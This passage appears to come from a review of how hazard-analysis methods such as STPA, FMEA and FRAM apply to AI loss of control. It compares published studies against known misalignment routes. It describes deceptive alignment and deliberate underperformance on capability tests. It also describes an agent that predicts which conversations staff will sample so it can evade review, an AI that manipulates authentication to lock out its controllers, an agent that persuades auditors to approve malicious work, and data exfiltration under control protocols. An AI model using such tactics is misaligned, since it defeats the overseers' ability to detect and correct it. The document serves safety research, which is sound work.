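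The third step has four fixed categories. Suppose the hospital's monitoring team can put the agent on hold. This control action can be unsafe in the following ways:

- **Not provided:** the team doesn't impose a hold while the agent is deleting live records.
- **Provided:** the team imposes a hold while the agent is moving records to a new database, and doctors can't find a complete copy in either place.
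- **Wrong time or order:** the team imposes the hold only after the records are gone.
- **Wrong duration:** the team lifts the hold before anyone has fixed the fault.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete", which can be shown by dividing the cases with yes-or-no questions. The controller either gives the command or doesn't. If it does, the command is either wrong for the situation or would have been right with different timing or a different duration. A command of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too gently, counts as wrong for the situation.

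In the fourth step, the explanation is often a false belief. STPA uses the term "process model" for what a controller believes about the process it controls. For example, the monitoring team might do nothing because it thinks the agent is working on the test copy. The feedback may have been false, late or missing, or the team may have misread or ignored it. Perhaps nobody ever built a way to tell the team which database the agent is using.

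A control structure with 24 control actions yields at most 24 × 4 = 96 prompts. The duration category doesn't apply to one-off commands, so if ten of the 24 were one-off commands, there would be 86. A prompt can lead to several unsafe control actions or to none, so the number of prompts the analyst has to consider doesn't predict how many unsafe control actions they will find. The count is still a useful guarantee, and a reviewer can check it against the worksheet, as with HAZOP's guide words.

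The 96 prompts cover only commands shown in the diagram. Suppose a contractor the analyst doesn't know about also has a password that can release the agent from its hold. The team could answer every prompt perfectly without ever considering the contractor's release command. Adding it to the diagram would produce up to four more prompts.

A car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device therefore disabled the cars when they travelled on a ferry. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use this case to show that accidents can happen without component failures, but it also shows why the system boundary matters. An analyst who had included only the car, the driver and the anti-theft device in the system might have answered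 every prompt without considering ferries.

Analysts do find some omissions during the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say an analysis can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and that the later steps help to identify missing feedback and controls. An analyst who asks what the monitoring team needs to know before lifting a hold may realise that nobody tells the team whether the fault has gone. If an unsafe control action doesn't match any hazard on the list, a hazard may be missing. Even confusing a command with feedback matters little, because the analyst considers missing and delayed feedback in the fourth step. But all these checks start from something in the diagram, so they are more likely to reveal a missing signal between two teams than a contractor nobody has mentioned.

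### Thomas's procedure for building scenarios

The fourth step of STPA has traditionally depended more on the analyst's ingenuity than the third. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" and sets out a more formal procedure. The analyst writes broad scenarios and looks for solutions, then refines the scenarios with more detail about the design and looks for solutions again. Every unsafe control action gets one broad scenario from each of four classes. Here they are for the monitoring team's failure to put the agent on hold while it deletes live records:

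| Class | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The feedback is right, but the controller acts unsafely | The team sees the deletions but has instructions to wait for a manager |
| 2. Feedback | The feedback doesn't show the true situation | The team's screen shows the live database as a test copy |
| 3. Control path | The controller gives the right command, but the process doesn't receive it properly | The team orders a hold, but the order never reaches the agent |
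| 4. Controlled process | The process receives the right command but doesn't respond properly | The agent receives the order but finishes its queue of deletions first |

Together, the four classes cover the whole loop, from feedback and decision to command delivery and response. Crossing them with the four types of unsafe control action gives 16 templates. If each of the 96 prompts led to one unsafe control action, the analyst would have 384 broad scenarios to consider.

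Thomas demonstrates the templates on the Mars Polar Lander, a mission whose outcome he already knew. The unsafe control action was shutting off the engines in the air. For the first class, the analyst imagines that the computer does this even though the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is still flying. An obvious solution is to require that the software never shut off the engines without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessment missed the gap because it relied on methods that look for failures, such as fault trees and a version of FMEA.

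Refining a scenario means asking why it would happen. Thomas (2024) notes in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, a shorter tutorial on the same procedure, that the answers may come from experts on the system and not from the STPA analyst. The analyst can help them with a general model of a controller, including its responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs and how it interprets its inputs. His lists of common causes end in "etc.", so the specific causes aren't exhaustive, even if the broad scenarios for a loop are.

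Thomas admits that the procedure adds rules and takes longer to teach and learn. He says it is unclear whether it also takes longer to carry out, and that it took less time in some cases. On one real project, experts needed less than 15 minutes to suggest several causes for a scenario.

He also claims that in every application the procedure found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. His 14 examples range from nuclear power and spacecraft to software at Google. Several are projects he worked on or theses from MIT, where he works, so this is mostly a developer's account of his own method. He adds that the formal structure "can enable" mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. Such a proof would cover only the loops in the diagram, so it would miss the contractor whom the analyst left out.

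### Do formal methods only rearrange their inputs?

A sceptic could argue that formal methods will never find a new route to misalignment:

1. A formal method starts from inputs that people supply, such as events, components or control actions.
2. Its fixed steps combine these inputs with each other or with a standard list of questions, and add no facts about the system.
3. When a step leaves a blank, such as why a controller acted unsafely, people fill it in from what they already know.
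4. What people know about how AI becomes misaligned is already in the alignment literature.
5. Therefore, a formal analysis of misalignment can only rearrange what the literature already contains.

The first premise holds for all the methods discussed here and for at least one method designed for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. Assessors go through a taxonomy of capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system has the opportunity to do) and areas of impact. They consider how these interact, and how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. This is more systematic than picking a few popular scenarios, but assessors still need a taxonomy to start from.

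The second premise is also true, but it only weakly supports the sceptic's conclusion. Every theorem in geometry follows from the axioms, but people still had to discover the theorems. Similarly, analysts can know every part of a system without having considered how the parts combine. Just 24 control actions form 276 pairs, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander supports this reply. Engineers expected the noise from its leg sensors, but Leveson and Thomas explain that the software wasn't supposed to be running when it occurred. The programmers had started the software early to spread out the processor's work. Both facts were available before the landing, but the requirements didn't address them together. A method that made someone consider them together could have saved the mission without any new information.

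However, combining ingredients systematically can't supply a missing one, such as E. Most combinations are harmless, so someone still has to judge which ones matter.

Thomas supports the third premise when he says that experts may have to provide the answers. But people often know things they have never connected with safety. A database technician might know that the test copy and the live database share a password, but mention it only when an analyst asks how a command meant for one could reach the other. The analyst can then add that route to the safety case, using only what the technician already knew.

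The fourth premise is the weakest, although it is fairly plausible for what happens during training. Suppose a team that had never heard of deceptive alignment used STPA to analyse a decision to release a model. Under Thomas's second class, they would consider test results that fail to show that the model is unsafe. They would probably suggest that the tests were too easy or that the questions had leaked into the training data. They might well not think of a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Deceptive alignment would fit the template, but the team wouldn't necessarily discover it, because the unfilled template is about as vague as "Humans fail to correct the system".

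The premise is much less plausible for the way a particular company runs its AI. An analyst can't learn from the alignment literature who holds which passwords, who may overrule the monitoring team or how long a warning takes to reach that team, but can find out by asking the company's staff. In theory, an analysis of how a developer works is therefore more likely to find new routes than one that takes its inputs from the alignment literature.

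An author who relies on a formal method should divide the claim of coverage into two. The first claim is that the analysts considered every prompt for their diagram, which a reviewer can check against the worksheet. The second is that the diagram includes everyone and everything that can start, change or stop the system, which needs evidence from outside the analysis, such as access logs, lists of passwords and interviews with staff.

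## Formal analyses that start from the alignment literature

Analysts who take their causes from the alignment literature and arrange them in a fault tree or an STPA table should expect to get mostly the same causes back. Researchers have tried this several times since 2016, so their results can be compared with the thirteen baseline routes.

### Early maps of catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe that begins with a "seed AI". A seed AI can improve its own hardware or software, and in their scenario it keeps doing so until it is far more intelligent than people and able to take over the world. The catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

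1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to give the AI safe goals and fail, or don't try.
5. The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from published work on superintelligence, so most of its branches were already familiar, but they combined some familiar ideas in new ways. To break down the fourth condition, they crossed three approaches to safe goals (mathematical proof before launch, training the AI while it improves itself, anything else) with five ways to fail (no attempt, flawed theory, faulty implementation, interference by an adversary, anything else) and two times (before or during self-improvement). That gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of the tree. One of them, an adversary interfering with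 the AI's training while it improves itself, is specific enough to plan for. But 14 of the 30 contain at least one "anything else", and nobody could design a test for those.

They also labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because it wasn't clear which applied. One joins the failure of safety measures built in before launch to the failure of measures taken during self-improvement. If either set of measures can make up for the other, both must fail, and the gate is an AND. If both sets are indispensable, one failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. If each set fails independently with a probability of 0.3, the AND gate gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Anyone who draws the gate has to decide whether one set can replace the other, or admit that they don't know, while someone writing a prose review can describe both without addressing the question.

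*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. The project team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and charted the main hypotheses from existing debates and the relationships between them. They built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the field's "cruxes", the points on which its debates depend. The team's software lets users assign probabilities to the hypotheses.

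Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complained that the literature relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". Their own eight speculative hazards are mostly familiar, including deception, power-seeking and "proxy misspecification", which is roughly specification gaming. Their more useful addition was a set of background factors from safety engineering, such as safety culture, alarm fatigue, the safety team's resources and pressure to compete. They objected to tracing every accident through a chain of causes to one root cause, because causes often form loops. For example, an understaffed safety team may investigate fewer alerts and so report fewer problems, which convinces managers that the team is large enough. Fault trees can't easily represent that loop, whereas STPA analysts draw control loops from the start.

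### Sixteen ways to lose control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to organise the causes of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who worked on the 2016 fault tree.) Barrett and colleagues wanted to give analysts a table of prompts for STPA's fourth step, writing loss scenarios for a particular system.

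They started from a very simple control loop. A human controller, such as the staff of a company that runs an AI service, sends commands to a process that contains an AI. The commands travel through an "actuator", such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, and the controller monitors the process through a "sensor". For each component of the loop, the team listed the general ways it can fail, adapted from the STPA handbook, and the characteristics of AI that could cause those failures. They then wrote scenarios connecting the characteristics to the failures.

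For example, the controller's process model, which is what the staff believe about the AI, fails when a belief is wrong. The relevant AI characteristics include its goals, capabilities, awareness of its situation and capacity for deception. Combining "wrong belief" with "goals" produces a scenario in which the staff think the AI pursues X, but training rewarded X′. The team calls this outer misalignment, a common name for a reward that doesn't match what the designers want. They call it inner misalignment when the model learns a goal that differs from the intended one. Alignment researchers had named both problems, along with deceptive alignment, before the team filled in the table.

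The table below compares the sixteen scenarios with the baseline. We sorted the scenarios ourselves because Barrett and colleagues did not check them against an earlier taxonomy.

| Component | Scenario | Closest earlier entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | Safety rules are missing because regulation lags or the parties can't agree | None; Cotra merely assumes weak precautions | New |
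| Controller's rules | Safety rules are vague, or go out of date as AI improves | Sharp left turn | Refined: operating rules need review as well as alignment techniques |
| Controller's rules | Staff know they should stop the AI but depend on it too much | Production web | Relabelled |
| Controller's rules | People relax safeguards too early | None | New |
| Controller's rules | The AI acts faster than staff can respond | Getting what you measure | Refined: staff reaction time needs a test |
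| Controller's beliefs | Outer misalignment | Playing the training game | Relabelled |
| Controller's beliefs | Inner misalignment | Playing the training game | Relabelled |
| Controller's beliefs | Deceptive alignment | Deception as the easier result | Relabelled |
| Controller's beliefs | The AI is more capable than staff believe, perhaps because it underperformed on purpose in tests | Sharp left turn; deception as the easier result | Refined: capability tests must rule out deliberate underperformance |
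| Controller's beliefs | The AI is less capable than staff believe | "Mistakes" in Shah and colleagues | Relabelled, though not misalignment |
| Controller's beliefs | Conditions change, the AI generalises badly and nobody notices | Shah's account of bad generalisation | Relabelled |
| Controlled process | An AI that shares the designers' aims refuses a harmful command | Paternalism, but there the AI deceives people | New |
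| Controlled process | The AI pursues only some of the intended goals and ignores commands that serve the rest | Specification gaming | Relabelled |
| Controlled process | The AI ranks the intended goals differently | Specification gaming; goal misgeneralisation | Relabelled |
| Controlled process | The AI has goals of its own and obeys only when that suits them | Resource-hungry planner | Relabelled |
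| Actuators and sensors | The AI manipulates the authentication system so that the real controller looks like an impostor | Resource-hungry planner, which prevents people from switching it off | Refined: shutdown tests must cover authentication |

Nine scenarios are relabelled, four are refined and three are new. Some of the relabelled scenarios overlap. For example, if an AI has goals of its own (a fault in the controlled process), the staff usually also have a false belief about its goals (a fault in the process model). A safety-case author could count these as two scenarios, but the same evidence about the AI's goals would bear on both.

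The overestimated AI is a borderline case. None of the thirteen baseline routes covers it, because the AI lacks ability rather than being misaligned. But Shah and colleagues already had a separate category for mistakes, so the scenario wouldn't surprise a reader of their full scheme. It belongs in a safety case for the whole system, under a different heading from misalignment.

### The three new scenarios

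The early relaxation of safeguards is the most useful of the three. Cotra's "Alex" waits until human control weakens, but the baseline's summary of her account doesn't trace how a company comes to weaken its own controls. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may treat a period without accidents as proof that they never needed the safeguards. New leaders may also care more about growth, or a country may drop its rules to compete.

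A quiet period is poor evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose that without the safeguard, accidents would happen at random about once every five years. The chance of a year with no accidents would still be e^(−1/5), or about 82 per cent, so managers learn very little from a quiet year about whether the safeguard works. A deceptively aligned model would make the record even less informative, because it would behave well until the managers relaxed. A safety case that relies on a safeguard should specify who may weaken it and what evidence they would need.

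The scenario is new compared with the baseline, but the idea came from safety engineering. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's finding that control systems often degrade as organisations become complacent. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also warned in 2022 that cutting inspections and maintenance makes failures more likely, although they didn't describe how a good safety record could lead to the cuts.

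The danger of an aligned AI refusing a harmful command is less obvious. Barrett and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags bomb plots. The agent discovers and starts using patterns that predict plots better than the agency's list of key terms. Staff check a sample of its work and see that it has passed over messages containing the key terms. They order it to go back to the list, which makes a missed plot more likely. The agent and the staff share the goal of preventing bombings, but the staff don't know why the agent ignored their list.

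The paternalistic city planner in the baseline also acts on its own judgement, but it lies to the residents and needn't be right. Barrett and Baum quote a closer match from the wider alignment literature, Soares's 2015 definition of "corrigibility" as cooperating with what an AI's creators "regard as a corrective intervention". That wording also covers corrections the creators are wrong to make, so the scenario adds to the baseline but isn't new to the field. It still matters to a safety-case author, because an agent could pass an obedience test by following the staff's bad order.

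The missing safety rules are the least impressive of the three. The DeepMind reviewers deliberately excluded catastrophes caused by people's poor decisions, so almost any scenario about regulation would seem new compared with their list. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" is also similar to the suggestion that nobody feels responsible for setting the rules.

### From a general table to a particular system

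Some relabelled causes become more informative when Barrett and colleagues apply them to the intelligence agency. In their example of deceptive alignment, the agent has information about how staff choose which conversations to check. It can therefore predict which ones they will check, handle those correctly and ignore its instructions in the rest.

Suppose the staff check one conversation in 20 at random, and the agent hides 20 incriminating ones. The chance that they sample at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the agent can predict which conversations they will check, it can avoid those, and the chance falls to zero. The safety case must now include a claim that the agent cannot find out how the staff sample, so the analysis has refined the cause instead of only relabelling it.

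In another scenario, developers have trained an agent to value privacy highly. It declines to flag conversations when doing so would identify the people involved, and those may well be the conversations the agency most needs to see. "The AI ranks the intended goals differently" is an accurate description, but the agency couldn't work out from it what to test. The agency could test for this behavior by giving the agent two versions of the same plot, one with names and one without.

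Barrett and colleagues found their table easy to apply, and many of its rows fitted the agency. But they invented the agency themselves, and nobody also analysed it without the table to compare the results. An experienced analyst who had only read about deceptive alignment might also have asked how the staff choose their samples.

Every row of the general table lists the same placeholder hazard, "System safety constraint X not met", and the table isn't based on any particular losses. Analysts have to replace the placeholder with a hazard from their own system before they can judge which causes matter.

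The team also considered only a system in operation, not its design or development. They left out interactions between AI systems, AI that assists or replaces the human controller, AI that improves itself, and malicious people. They mentioned the layers of management and regulation above the controller only for their effect on the safety rules. As a result, three baseline routes have no counterpart among the sixteen scenarios: the influence-seeking cascade, reward tampering, and the misaligned AI with a human accomplice. An author who used this table instead of the baseline would lose those routes and gain the three new ones.

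Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary. They didn't compare their framework with others, so they don't claim it is better. They say it is an open question whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's. To their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee that analysts will find every hazard and every pathway to loss of control.

### Failure tables with and without deceptive alignment

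The FMEA row for "Deceptive alignment occurs" is a plainer case of relabelling. Touzet and colleagues, including Steve Barrett, extend that row with a criticality analysis, which ranks failures by importance. They rate the failure's severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low.

Analysts who do this with numbers usually score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores. Deceptive alignment might get 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, the same product as a moderately harmful but frequent billing error scored 5 × 8 × 5. The separate scores are more informative than the product, because a safety-case author can see from a 10 for detection that ordinary testing is not reliable for that failure. However, the analyst already knew that deception is hard to detect before assigning the score.

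Touzet and colleagues also use deceptive alignment in a bow-tie diagram, which puts the causes of a critical event on the left and its consequences on the right. Here the event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent, and deceptive alignment is one of the causes. The FMEA listed it as a failure mode, so the same term can fill either role, and neither analysis explains how deception arises. The bow-tie does have a place for safeguards, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and tools for examining a model's internals.

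*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows what an analysis can miss when it doesn't start from the alignment literature. Its AI-FMEA lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for twelve failure modes, none of which is a misaligned goal or deceptive alignment. The closest is "Unsafe actions", which it attributes to ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target or the lack of a way to undo an action. Clearer procedures wouldn't help with an agent that understood its instructions but pursued a different goal.

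Another of their failure modes, "Evaluation-containment failure", covers agents that reach real systems during a test. The causes are reduced safeguards, unintended network access, and overlap between test targets and real ones. These explain how an agent could leave the test environment, but not why it would carry on once outside.

This supports the earlier argument that a formal template can have room for deceptive alignment without leading anyone to think of it. However, Pan and colleagues set out to study reliability and may have considered misaligned goals a separate subject, so this isn't a clean test. Their table also includes failures that the baseline lacks. For example, an agent may keep acting on outdated information in its memory, or several agents may lose a critical fact as they summarise it for one another. Most of these failures concern reliability, but they could contribute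 to harm from a misaligned system.

Some of their controls would also limit a misaligned agent, even though the table doesn't mention misalignment. Pan and colleagues advise developers to describe an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account. An independent gate that the agent cannot override should check each action. This gate could stop the hospital agent from deleting live records whether the cause was specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or an unlisted cause, so it would also reduce *u*, the risk from unlisted routes.

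### What structure adds to known routes

According to Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 framework for probabilistic risk assessment trace pathways forwards from what the system can do to the harm it might cause, and backwards from an area of impact to the features that would make harm possible. For the hospital agent, an assessor working forwards might start with its ability to write database commands. An assessor working backwards from lost patient records would ask what else could destroy them, and might notice that the agent can also delete the backups.

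The assessors then place each risk in a band, using standard descriptions of each level, record their assumptions and uncertainties, and combine the results in a report card. Bands suit this subject better than exact probabilities because there are few past failures to calculate probabilities from. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many routes the framework has found that an informal list had missed, so their description supports the claim that the framework is thorough more strongly than the claim that it finds routes informal lists miss.

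They also point out that building a risk model helps even before anyone adds numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and reveals missing evidence and bottlenecks. In Barrett and colleagues' loop, for example, the AI influences the feedback that the staff use to judge it, which shows that deception and weak monitoring aren't independent.

A structured table also makes a safety case easier to update. Barrett and colleagues show how to sort their table by AI characteristic as well as by hazard. Suppose a developer finds that a new version of its model is much better at recognising tests. The safety-case author can look up "situational awareness", find the scenarios that depend on it and check which claims need fresh evidence. If the scenarios were listed as prose accounts, the author would have to reread them all.

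Fault trees help to show which condition each piece of evidence bears on. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the catastrophe requires all six conditions, so strong evidence that any one of them is false would rule it out. They also connected safeguards to particular events. They linked review boards separately to each way of creating a seed AI, because a board might restrain a large, dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerged from existing networks. An analyst who draws such links can't simply assume that a board works against every route.

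Authors can get part of this benefit without a full hazard analysis by adding a few columns to an informal taxonomy. For each known route, they could record which command would stop it, who can give the command, what information that person needs and what evidence shows the command works. For the misaligned AI that recruits an employee to help steal its weights, the command might be to revoke the employee's access, and the security team would need to see unusual downloads before the transfer finished. If nobody monitors downloads at weekends, the author has found a gap in the defences against a route already on the list.

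## Case studies that start from how an AI developer works

Analysts who took their causes from alignment research mostly ended up with the same causes. Two other studies start with the company that runs the AI and examine who gives orders, who receives warnings and how long each step takes. Formal methods are most likely to find new routes to a hazard here, if they can find any, because taxonomies of misalignment don't cover a company's reporting lines.

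Earlier work of this kind dealt with simpler products. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They say none of these cases involves agentic AI. In the paper, since revised, they describe a kind of loss scenario they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system's behavior faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. They also found missing feedback between teams, for example when developers train a model on a dataset that another group collected at another time.

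### A generic developer and its coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed an imaginary company that resembles today's leading AI developers. Its engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. Loss of control here means that staff can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

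The team based the company on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their safety measures, and on laws such as California's SB 53, which covers frontier developers. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards. The company restricts access to its models' weights, monitors the agent automatically and has people examine a small share of the flagged cases. Staff review the agent's code before merging it, at least some agents run in restricted environments, and employees can report worrying behaviour. The team asked what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

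Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP but chose STPA and two less familiar methods, STECA and FRAM. They argue that fault trees and FMEA focus on failing parts, whereas people might lose control gradually without any part failing. They also argue that HAZOP assumes orderly steps with a clear purpose.

### Duties without a named owner

Engineers use systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) on an early plan that describes who will control what, with which commands and feedback. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

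AI developers don't publish such plans, so the team wrote one from the public documents. They first entered each control relationship in a table with columns for the controller, the command, the process and the feedback. Where the sources didn't specify an entry, they wrote "absent" rather than guess. The table has 21 rows, and the team used it to identify about 50 gaps and open questions. They then compared the plan's requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They don't report how many requirements received each mark.

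The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement but much thinner on who makes the rules. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, such as a list of permitted commands, without identifying who writes the rules. If nobody maintains the rules, they could gradually loosen. Code reviewers wouldn't notice, because they judge one change at a time. The third gap is that a named executive can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the documents name nobody with the authority to cut back its use.

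These are gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues say that the owners may well exist inside the companies. An outside auditor can't tell, but an employee writing a safety case could easily find out. The check is worth making because a claim like "we will pause the model if the monitors fail" means little until somebody has the job of pausing it. An empty cell in a table becomes a route to harm only under further conditions, for example if the monitoring team and the deployment team each think the other will order the pause.

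### Orders that arrive too late

For the STPA, the team listed six losses and eight hazards. The losses range from lost revenue to loss of human control over the company's code. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities. Another is that the agent works faster than staff can detect and stop a problem.

The case study's control structure has three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself. Together they have seven control actions. Each can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 28 combinations to consider, and the study's table lists 22 unsafe control actions. The analysis then used Thomas's four classes of scenario. A language model wrote about 250 specific loss scenarios, which proved too detailed to be useful, so a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

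Their main example is a safety team that shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. Perhaps the team recognised the danger but the company's decision procedure took too long, or perhaps the warning sat in a queue. No component has to fail in either case. A safety-case author could turn the finding into a requirement:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm.

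Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring of internal coding agents has a delay of about 30 minutes. Suppose the company then takes 20 minutes to decide to stop an agent and one minute to stop it (both figures are invented). The shutdown can prevent only harm that takes longer than about 51 minutes to happen. A faster off switch would save at most one minute, so the company should work on speeding up detection and decisions first.

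The diagram also limits the search to seven control actions. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The safety team can shut the agent down or replace its output. The agent can write code and run commands. Nobody in the diagram can release a new model or change the monitoring rules, so none of the 28 prompts would lead an analyst to consider a badly timed upgrade, a problem the researchers found using FRAM.

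### Harm without a failure

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method. The analyst divides work into activities, called functions, and records what each one needs and produces. The output of one function may be the input of another or control how people carry it out. All work varies a little. For example, an engineer sometimes writes vague instructions, and a reviewer is sometimes in a hurry. The analyst considers what would happen if several functions varied at once, each still within acceptable limits.

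Carlucci and colleagues used six functions: developing software with the agent, the agent's own coding, merging the code, monitoring the agent, providing the infrastructure, and setting policies. They described four patterns that could lead to loss of control.

**Correlated drift.** The people who set policies influence the first four functions at once. Over several months they grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible by itself. But they all come from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms, so the safeguards weaken together.

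If a harmful change has to pass three independent checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of such changes, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³ = 0.001. If drift raises each miss rate to 20 per cent, the chance becomes 0.2³ = 0.008, which is eight times as high. A company that inspected each check separately would see only that its miss rate had doubled, and could easily consider that tolerable.

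**The gap after an upgrade.** When the company switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitors still suit the old model. This could happen if engineers get the new model before the company has finished testing it or adapting its monitors. It is close to the scenario that Rismani and colleagues consider unique to AI.

**The agent's work becomes the standard.** The agent writes code and tests, the company merges them, and the agent later reads them as background for its next task. If the agent wrongly considers a safety check redundant, then after enough cycles much of the company's code will lack the check, and the test suite won't test for it.

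**Explanations that bias the reviewer.** The agent submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, and may not judge independently whether it is safe. More time wouldn't solve this, because the explanation influences careful reviewers too.

The team had to adapt FRAM slightly because analysts who use it normally assume that technology behaves steadily and that people cause most of the variation. An AI agent's behavior varies as much as a person's, and it does so at machine speed.

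### Discarded patterns and missing data

Carlucci and colleagues also report two FRAM patterns that they rejected. In one, the agent leaked data through side effects of its normal work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, decay in the control infrastructure, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting these patterns is useful because readers can see that the team didn't count everything the method produced as a finding.

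It is harder to tell how much the team's language models shaped the results. The models wrote and grouped the STPA scenarios, helped process the documents, and suggested links and patterns for FRAM. The team checked the output but warns that this help may skew which scenarios people consider. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios from a language model to be correct and useful. These are good scores, but they don't measure how many important scenarios the model failed to suggest, which a claim about coverage depends on.

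The software around the model needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and instructions that change between runs. A language model was also very probably trained on the alignment literature, so a deception scenario it produces may come from that literature rather than from Thomas's four classes.

The biggest weakness is the lack of operational data. FRAM is a method for studying how people actually work, but the team had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They can't say whether safeguards are drifting at any real company, and they decline to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They also accept that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same sources.

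A developer could check much of this from its own records. The team suggests tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so the team recommends publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### A research agent that might steal code

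*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes its scenario from a sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. In the scenario, an AI company gives an agent access to confidential code so that it can run experiments, but doesn't know whether the agent can be trusted. The safety case relies on "AI control", safeguards that should prevent harm even if the agent is trying to cause it. Other models monitor the agent's work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious.

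Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, taking the hazards from a threat model that he assumed somebody had already developed. The four hazards he printed all concern the agent leaking data or preparing to. He then concentrated on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. His analysis therefore began with the assumption that the agent may be scheming to steal code. The study can show what an analyst learns about the safeguards after making that assumption, but it can't show that STPA would lead anyone to discover deceptive alignment or any of the 18 hazards.

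He traced four unsafe control actions back to their causes, choosing them for variety and not for importance:

- The team that runs the safeguards detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown. The project is urgent, the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- An order to reset the agent's memory between tasks doesn't work because of a software bug, and nobody verifies the reset.
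- The human auditor approves malicious work because the agent has persuaded them, and nobody gives a second opinion.
- The agent keeps information from one task to the next despite the resets, and the company's checks don't look for this.

Mylius calls the causes he found "novel" and argues that unstructured methods might miss them. He compares his work with the safety case by Korbak and colleagues, which he acknowledges was a sketch they never meant to be exhaustive. He adds that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

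He also shows how to build a safety case from the results. The case starts with a claim that the company prevents each loss, supports it with claims about the hazards, and continues down through unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to the evidence. A reviewer can trace any piece of evidence back up to the loss it concerns. But if the threat model omits a nineteenth hazard, the safety case will also lack every claim that belongs under it, and the gap won't be visible in the structure.

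### Relabelled, refined or new?

Neither study checked its findings against an alignment taxonomy, so the table below compares their main findings with the thirteen baseline routes. The verdicts are judgement calls, and a reader could reasonably reverse some of them.

| Study and method | Finding | Closest earlier entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci, STECA | A named executive can widen a model's use, but nobody is named who can pause it | None | New |
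| Carlucci, STECA | Nobody is named who maintains the rules that the safeguards enforce | None | New |
| Carlucci, STPA | Staff stop the agent too late because a warning or decision takes too long | Playing the training game, where the model acts when control slips | Refined: the whole response needs a time limit |
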